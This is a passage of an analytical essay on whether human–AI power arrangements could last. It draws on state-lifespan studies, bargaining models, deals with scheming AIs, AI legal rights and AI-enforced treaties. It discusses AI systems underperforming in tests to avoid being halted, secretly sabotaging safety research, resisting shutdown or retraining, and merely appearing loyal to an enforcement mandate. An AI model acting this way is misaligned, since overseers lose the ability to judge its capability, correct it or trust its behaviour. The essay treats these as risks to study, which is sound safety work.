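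These averages don't support the idea that slow technical change prolongs rule. Arbesman's empires all date from before 600 CE, when technology changed slowly, yet on average they didn't last as long as Ciliberti's, which include modern ones. The comparison is rough because the two datasets draw their boundaries differently. Tokugawa Japan's 265 years weren't exceptional either, though its long internal peace was more remarkable. If states lasted 220 years on average and had a constant hazard rate, 30% of them would last at least 265 years.

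Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues reached a different conclusion about ageing in 2023. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death at each age, to two collections of premodern states. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) gives the sizes of the collections as 324 and 291 states. In both, a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries, then stayed high and fairly steady.

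The two patterns differ only for young states. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" would require the risk to fall with age, and neither pattern shows that. Past rulers often had centuries to make their rule more secure, but on average they don't seem to have managed it.

Scheffer's team suggested that states may recover more slowly from each successive shock. *Resilience* describes their example of the Pueblo societies, maize farmers in what is now the south-western United States. Population fell and violence rose in crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and the societies recovered more slowly each time. The crises came about two centuries apart on average, in a region that had nothing like an industrial revolution.

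All these figures depend on what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes full collapses, conquests, changes of dynasty and changes in the form of government, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. A stricter version from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. Under that rule, a palace coup that brought in a new dynasty wouldn't count.

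Kemp left out 30 political entities, including Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Venetian Empire, because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. Ciliberti counts Elam and the Republic of Venice among his five longest-lived empires, so leaving them out could make very old states look rarer than they were.

Survival can also hide change. According to a University of Exeter statement about the study, some societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. A treaty between humans and AI might similarly keep its name for a thousand years while the parties rewrote everything in it.

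### Population growth and rivalry within elites

Structural-demographic theory tries to explain why states repeatedly break down without an external cause. The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed it, and Peter Turchin developed it further. Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, including Turchin, apply it to the last Chinese dynasty in *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (2023).

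In the theory, a new state brings order, and its population grows. Eventually there are too many people for the land, so food becomes expensive and wages fall. The number of wealthy and educated families grows too, but the number of prestigious posts doesn't, and disappointed candidates become potential leaders of a revolt. Meanwhile the state has more people to govern and defend, and its spending outruns its taxes. Orlandi and colleagues combine these pressures in a political stress index:

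PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD.

MMP measures how ready ordinary people are to revolt, EMP does the same for elites, and SFD measures the state's financial distress. Because the index multiplies the three, a 50% rise in each more than triples the index. A drought or lost war that a less strained society would have survived can then set off a crisis.

Orlandi and colleagues studied the Qing dynasty using farmland per person, the number of candidates and pass rates in the state examinations, and the government's budget balance. The population grew fourfold and peaked in the nineteenth century, while the number of elite positions stagnated. The Taiping Rebellion of 1851–64 killed more than 20 million people. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed the examinations. Orlandi and colleagues conclude that neither foreign attacks nor natural disasters could have brought down the dynasty without these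 internal strains.

The theory would weaken the case for relying on technological maturity to end the drift, since population growth and competition for posts need no inventions. However, technology contributed to both the growth of the Qing population and the revolution of 1911. American crops helped to feed the growing population, and some of the soldiers who began the revolution belonged to new army units with modern weapons. Tokugawa Japan fits the theory loosely, because its population hardly grew after the early eighteenth century and it had no civil war until after the Americans arrived.

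Devereaux objects to the search for general laws of history. Turchin's models treat people of a given class as interchangeable, but individuals such as Temujin and Jamukha were not. The ancient evidence is also too poor for the measurements the theory needs. Estimates of the population of Roman Italy range from about 5 million to three or four times that. Historians have only one figure for the size of the top Roman census class, from 225 BCE, and it may be wrong. Devereaux suspects that people who claim to measure a surplus of elites in ancient societies are reading their theory into the data.

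The Qing records are much better than the Roman ones, so this objection is weaker for them. But one dynasty is a small test, and measures that all worsen for decades will seem to explain rising unrest whether or not they cause it. A stronger test would be to publish forecasts for many states in advance and include the states that avoided a crisis in the results.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model in which 30% of states end in a structural-demographic crisis and neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all collapse from within, because few rivals are strong enough to conquer them. The model assumes structural-demographic theory, so it can't confirm the theory, but it illustrates how merging all states into one might remove the danger of conquest and leave the danger of internal collapse.

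Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, blame administration instead. In their model an empire of size *x* grows or shrinks according to

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*r* − Ω),

where *r* is its natural rate of expansion and Ω is the burden of running it, which grows exponentially. The empire starts to shrink once Ω exceeds *r*. As evidence, they note that Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5–7% a year. Their fitted value for the growth of Britain's burden is 7%.

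Roman and colleagues fit the curve to 14 empires, but Ω grows with time whatever the empire does, so the equation guarantees a decline. They also smoothed out some sudden losses as probable quirks of record-keeping, including the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did become independent in 1822. Ciliberti's data look less like a gradual decline, since empires that lasted less than three centuries typically stayed near their maximum size until they ended, and only longer-lived ones shrank noticeably first. If administration is still part of the problem, capable AI officials might do more to solve it than the end of invention would.

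### Which causes of collapse maturity would remove

| Cause | Example | Would maturity remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imported technology | American steamships in Japan, 1853 | Yes, once all parties have the same technology |
| Climate | Poor Nile floods around 2200 BCE | Mostly, if the state keeps reserves of food and energy |
| Succession | The end of Egypt's Old Kingdom | Only if rulers stop dying or agree on how to replace them |
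| Invasion | The Mongol conquest of the Song | Only if the final weapons favour defenders |
| Population pressure | Qing China | No, if people or AI systems keep multiplying |
| Rivalry within elites | Failed examination candidates under the Tang and Qing | No |

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that made past governments unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, changes in technology or society that favour new values, and internal rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without attacking. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

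*AGI and Lock-in* argues that none of these causes has to persist. A world government would have no foreign rivals, medicine or AI could end the effect of ageing on politics, and no new technology would appear after maturity. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside. Loyal AI systems would do neither, and an uprising without such help would have little chance against a far stronger state. Past instability is therefore weak evidence that stability will be impossible.

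That conclusion is reasonable for a single dominant institution run by loyal AI, because no past state resembled one. It is less convincing when humans and AI systems both hold power, because each side is then a foreign power to the other, and the AI systems may not be the loyal soldiers who prevent a rebellion. Maturity by itself provides only one of the remedies. The others require a world government, an end to ageing or dependable alignment, any of which might come long before maturity or never.

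Even if these remedies removed nine-tenths of the risk faced by the empires Arbesman studied, an arrangement would have only a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

### Stent's forecast of a calm society

In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted that progress would reach its limit within a few decades. He thought that insecurity gives people a strong will to control the world around them, and that parents pass on less of this will to their children as progress makes life safer. Eventually, too few people would want further progress for it to continue. A small minority would keep the machines running while everyone else lived at leisure, in a society that Stent compared to Polynesia.

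Stent also believed that chemistry and biology had few deep problems left, and that physics was becoming too expensive and too obscure to continue for long. He was wrong about biology, at least. Within four years scientists had learned to splice genes, and the field has grown enormously since.

Dickerson objected that Stent had ignored the Neolithic Revolution. Farming also freed many people from the search for food, and its technology changed little for thousands of years after the first plants and animals were domesticated. A few early farmers may have spent their spare time idly, but others used the surplus to support craftsmen, cities and writing. It also supported kings and armies, who fought often throughout Egyptian and Chinese history.

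Comfort doesn't seem to have weakened ambition among the elites of Qing China, where candidates from families that could afford years of study competed for a limited number of posts. Even if Stent were right about most people, the few who still wanted power would run the machines and face a population with little interest in stopping them. His explanation also depends on how parents raise children, so it gives no reason to expect AI systems to lose interest in power.

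### How far the comparison reaches

A society with stagnant technology can still be far below what physics allows. Tokugawa Japan could control its own gunsmiths, but it couldn't stop the United States from building better warships. At technological maturity no outsider could arrive with better weapons, so the shogunate's fall in 1868 is weak evidence of what would happen then. The calm before 1853 is a better guide. Egypt's intermediate periods and most changes of dynasty in China are more relevant than the shogunate's fall, because they happened without a sudden jump in anyone's technology.

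Historians also know most about states that lasted long enough to leave records. Egypt's dry climate preserved papyrus and its kings built in stone, while Chinese dynasties commissioned histories of the ones before them. Many short-lived states must have left no trace, so the true average lifespan was probably shorter than the published figures, although gaps in the records could also make one long-lived state look like several short ones.

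The largest difference from human–AI arrangements is that all the parties in these cases were human. The founder of the Ming dynasty was born a poor peasant, joined a rebel army and became emperor. Peasants could replace emperors because they had the same natural abilities and could learn to command armies and govern. Humans might have no such chance against AI systems that were better at everything, so AI rule may be harder to overthrow than the short lives of dynasties suggest. Human rule may also be in more danger than they suggest, since no emperor had subjects far more capable than any human.

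The relationship between people and farm animals is a closer match for a gap that large. It has lasted some ten thousand years, and the animals have never been able to renegotiate it. It has still changed a great deal, most recently through factory farming, but the changes came from what people wanted and what their technology allowed.

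## Making an arrangement hold before capability stops growing

Humans still have bargaining power that farm animals never had, because they build the chips, run the power stations and can switch AI systems off. That leverage matters most before capability stops growing, because technological maturity would preserve bad arrangements as well as good ones. In the earlier example based on Mohseni's model, an AI with fixed values left humans with 150% of their old welfare if capability stopped at 10 and 75% if it stopped at 100, and nothing later moved them from one outcome to the other.

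### The struggle before an expected freeze

People who expect the last arrangement to be permanent have more reason to fight over it, which could make the period before it less stable. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, points out that rulers who stop ageing would enjoy power for much longer, so even purely selfish ones would try harder to keep it. Rulers may also see keeping power as a duty. A liberal might refuse to risk a fascist takeover in some later century, and a fascist could reason the same way about liberals.

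Bargaining theory supports this argument only in part. In the earlier dispute over $100, where a fight costs each side $20, any split that gives both at least 30% keeps the peace. Suppose the prize is worth $100 because the winner would hold it for only a few decades. If the winner would keep it forever, it might be worth $10,000. Each side would then expect $4,980 from fighting, so only a split that gives both at least 49.8% would keep the peace.

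A peaceful split still exists, so high stakes alone don't cause a war. But when the stakes are high, even a small misjudgement can prevent agreement. In the first case, both sides could believe they had a 70% chance of winning and still agree on an even split, whereas in the second, agreement becomes impossible once both put their chances above 50.2%.

The range narrows because war destroys a fixed amount while the amount at stake grows. If war instead always destroyed 20% of what was at stake, the range would stay at 40–60% however long the arrangement lasted. For a dispute over the whole reachable universe, the narrow range seems more realistic unless the war could destroy both sides. A war on Earth would leave distant galaxies untouched, and a ten-year delay in reaching them would lose only about one part in 500 million.

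The argument also fails for parties that would be nearly satisfied with much less than everything. Suppose each party values a share by its square root, so a quarter of the prize is half as good as the whole. An even chance of everything or nothing is then worth the same as a certain quarter. Two such parties would both prefer any split between 25% and 75% to a war with even odds, even if the war destroyed nothing. An AI with insatiable goals would be more willing to take the gamble.

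Even if the two sides never fight, they may waste a great deal on arming, because the final settlement will probably reflect how strong each side is when growth stops. In the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 contest model, each side's expected share of the prize equals its share of total spending. Each does best by spending a quarter of what the prize is worth, and they end up with half each, as they would have if neither had spent anything.

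Permanence can also help. Under Powell's condition, a bargain breaks down because the rising side could demand more later. If the final terms bound that side, the declining side would have less to fear. The worst time is when both sides expect a freeze but power is still shifting, because the declining side may soon be locked into its worst terms.

### Halting AI development

Humans who expect to fall behind can stop AI development, which is a milder option than war. Proposition 5 in Mohseni's paper describes when they would do so, using two periods. In the first, humans and AI have a bargain that gives each side a payoff. Humans can then halt development, which preserves those payoffs, or continue, in which case they must bargain again with an AI that is more capable, needs them less and could do them more harm. They halt if the second bargain would leave them worse off than the first.

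Suppose humans start with 30% of resources and AI has made those resources five times as productive for them. By Mohseni's formula, their welfare is 123% of what it was before AI. The AI's capability is 10, so its 70% of resources gives it an output of 7. Continuing to develop the AI would raise its capability to 100 and make human resources ten times as productive as before AI, but it would also make the AI fully independent. If the AI doesn't care about humans and a conflict would reduce their welfare by half its pre-AI level, they expect to end up at 50% of that level, so they halt development.

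Both sides lose when humans halt. If the AI could bind itself to leave humans 20% of resources, human welfare would reach 137% of its old level and the AI's output would be 80. Any binding promise between about 15% and 93% would be better for both sides than halting. The second part of Proposition 5 generalizes this example. If the AI can commit in the first period to a later share, humans halt only when no later division would make one side better off than halting without making the other worse off.

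Humans have to know how capable the AI is to halt in time, and Proposition 6 shows why they may not. If humans would stop a very capable AI, and such AIs are fairly rare, a capable one benefits from underperforming in tests. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to it and tests catch 40% of attempts at concealment. It then hides its ability whenever the burden of hiding is less than 60 on the same scale. An AI that cares about humans may do the same if it wants to continue, so concealment reveals little about its values. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

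He also advises building commitment devices while humans can still call a halt. A device has to bind a party that may one day be clever enough to get around it, and its terms reflect each side's bargaining power when it is made. An AI side that wants to continue has to offer humans something for permission only while they can refuse. In the example, humans could hold out for well over 15% before the transition, but the AI would offer them nothing afterwards.

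### Deals with today's AI systems

Humans are the stronger side for now, so their promises are the ones that most need to be believable. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Developers could pay such a system to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of it would stay invested until society had stabilized and people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. This would give the AI a stake in humans remaining in control.

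An AI has little reason to believe such an offer. It can't sue anyone, and as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, humans control much of what it sees and remembers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a single company can't promise resources that belong to future generations. If AI improves quickly, a system may also be both useful enough to be worth paying and weak enough to accept for only a short time. The taxonomy recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, experts disagree about what a deal would look like and whether the idea is worth considering.

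Short-term deals would at least give AI systems a record of whether humans keep their promises. Payment after the transition is harder to rely on because it depends on the stability that the deal is supposed to help create.

### Legal rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, hope that ordinary trade can prevent conflict between humans and AI systems. Under current law AI systems are property, so a company will switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and a capable system has reason to resist. They argue that a right not to be switched off wouldn't solve this, because it would only transfer value from humans to AI systems, and humans could withdraw the right when it became expensive.

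One proposal is that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. In an example used to support it, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 3 if they trade honestly and 1 if they don't trade. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, so nobody risks trading. If a court makes the buyer pay damages and legal costs, the buyer gets only 2 by cheating, and both do better by keeping their word.

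A contract not to fight would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no one to sue the attacker. But billions of small trades, in which humans might get medicines and AI systems might get computing power, would create wealth that a war would destroy.

Such trade can last only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI better than humans at everything could gain by leaving them its least valuable work. If an hour of the AI's time is worth 1,000 and repairing a server takes it a minute, it can pay a human up to about 17 for the repair. This changes if humans and AIs need the same scarce input. If the energy that supports a person for an hour could instead run another AI for an hour, the AI gives up work worth 1,000 to save about 17. Salib and Goldstein accept this exception and agree that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate.

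Mohseni objects that the gains from trade shrink to nothing as AI becomes independent. Once human help is worth less than the resources humans keep, an AI that doesn't care about humans would do better to seize their property, unless something made doing so harmful to the AI.

Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to delay that point. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, and could punish violations more heavily than the immediate harm would justify. Humans could also keep an emergency system that could cripple advanced chip production, which would hurt AI systems more than people. At technological maturity, a ban on self-improvement would achieve nothing, and the threat to chip factories would work only while humans could still reach them. Legal rights therefore look more useful for getting through the transition than as a final settlement.

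Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, since giving up something valuable to AI systems that are still weak shows that humans intend to cooperate. Some people worry that nobody could take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would unite to do so if AI systems did something frightening enough. But that possibility weakens the signal, because peaceful systems can't rely on their rights if one system's attack could lead humans to take every system's property.

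### Treaties that AI enforces

If humans have nothing left to sell or threaten, something else has to enforce the terms. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give them enough military power to uphold it. MacAskill describes a similar treaty between two countries in his essay for Forethought. Between humans and an AI population, it would take six steps, each of which could fail:

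1. The parties agree on a text. Written rules leave gaps, and each side will read them in its own favour. A promise of a tenth of all energy, for instance, doesn't settle who measures it. How to turn written norms into something AI systems reliably comply with is an open question, according to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025).
2. They train an AI to uphold the text. It may learn a slightly different aim, or only learn to look loyal. In November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, warned that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.
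3. Both sides check the result. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if people learn to read an AI's aims from its internal workings. Two countries could send equally skilled inspectors. Humans dealing with a far more capable AI population would need AI inspectors, whose own loyalty they would have to check.
4. They hand over enforcement. In MacAskill's version, every military and police AI in both countries upholds the treaty. If one side hides an army, the enforcer may be too weak to punish it. If the enforcer can defeat either side, it could also rule both.
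5. They store protected copies of the enforcer. Error correction and resets would keep it as it was, including any fault the inspectors had missed. A side with a copy could also search it in private for inputs that fool it.
6. They agree on how to amend the text. If one side can change it alone, the other has no protection. If both must consent, either can block the repair of a mistake that benefits it.

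If each of the six steps has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all six work is 74%. At 99% each, it is 94%.

Most of these failures concern whether the enforcer does what the parties meant. Mohseni writes that "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer". He argues that only two kinds of enforcer remain after humans lose their leverage. One is a second AI, and the arrangement then depends on how much that AI cares about people. The other is a limit within the first AI's own design, which he also counts as alignment.

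Moving the question may still make it easier to answer. The enforcer only has to uphold one text, which is a narrower aim than promoting human welfare in general. Both sides also have a reason to test the enforcer. But a fault in a single enforcer could undo the whole arrangement at once.

The enforcer's job should also get easier at technological maturity. Until then, its builders must keep upgrading it to match increasingly capable parties, repeating the training and checks each time. Suppose capability grows by ten orders of magnitude and each order requires an upgrade. If each upgrade has a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault is about 26%. Once capability stops growing, the parties could stop upgrading the enforcer. But the treaty has to begin when an enforcer is hardest to trust, because humans would lose their leverage by waiting. The Straits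 Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that nobody has reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

### Securing a little at a time

A treaty doesn't have to be permanently secure when the parties sign it. Under MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity", a world government could start out secure for 10 years and double that period at each stage. After three stages, it would have ruled for 70 years and be preparing for the next 80.

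In the earlier example, where the risk started at 5% and halved with each stage, the chance of never falling was about 90%. If the risk shrank by only a tenth with each stage, the chance would still be about 60%.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons why starting small is easier. The founders don't have to pay for all the stability at once, they can begin before the best methods have been invented, and they can leave open exactly what they want to preserve. A rich society might need only a small share of its wealth to pay for stability. People may also want some stability soon, because AI could cause so much upheaval within a few years that ordinary people would struggle to live through it safely.

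A treaty is harder to extend in this way than a dictatorship because both parties have to want the extension. An AI side that expected to be much stronger in ten years might keep the treaty only until then. Each stage therefore has to reduce what either side could gain by breaking the treaty, for example by moving more weapons under joint control.

Terms could also become permanent through gradual entrenchment, without anyone deciding that they should. MacAskill thinks the point of no return may come before the technology for lasting control exists. He suggests that America's founders might have shaped the far future if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on their ideals.

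The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, with a review every five years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and kept the reviews. Even so, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Permanent terms or regular review

Terms that are hard to change protect whichever side expects to become weaker. If the parties renegotiate everything every 25 years, the growing side can ask for more each time, and the other side may prefer to fight before the next review. But terms that are hard to change also make it hard to correct any mistakes the parties make, such as misjudging what humans need, overlooking beings who deserve a share, or writing in moral views that their successors find appalling.

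Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terms have a 20% chance of containing a serious mistake, which a review would find and correct, and that each review carries a 2% chance that the stronger side will use it to overturn the arrangement. Ten reviews then carry a combined 18% risk of overturning the arrangement, slightly less than the 20% risk they remove, while forty carry a 55% risk. A few early reviews would probably catch most mistakes, but they are also likely to take place while power is still shifting.

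The parties also have to decide what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the old terms lapse, the stronger side can refuse to renew them and take whatever it could get by force. If the old terms continue, the weaker side stays protected, but either side can keep a mistake in place by refusing to change it.

One compromise is to fix a few terms and leave the rest open. Germany's constitution of 1949 lets two-thirds majorities amend most of its articles, but it bars any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy. A treaty could similarly fix a minimum share for humans and a ban on force, and leave both sides free to renegotiate trade, territory and the status of new kinds of mind.

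Britain has proposed a term meant to be permanent. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office calls on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The first of its four guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

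Mohseni's reasoning suggests the timing is good, because humans still have leverage. But the announcement includes no means of enforcement, a later government could abandon the policy, and the AI Security Institute's warning implies that nobody can yet guarantee the first guardrail.

The word "always" also conflicts with secure rights for AI systems. A system that humans may switch off at any time can't count on keeping its property, so it has the motive to resist that Salib and Goldstein worry about. If AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, permanent human control could also seriously wrong them. Humans could still correct that mistake by granting rights later, although they might never choose to. If they gave up control too early, they might be unable to regain it.
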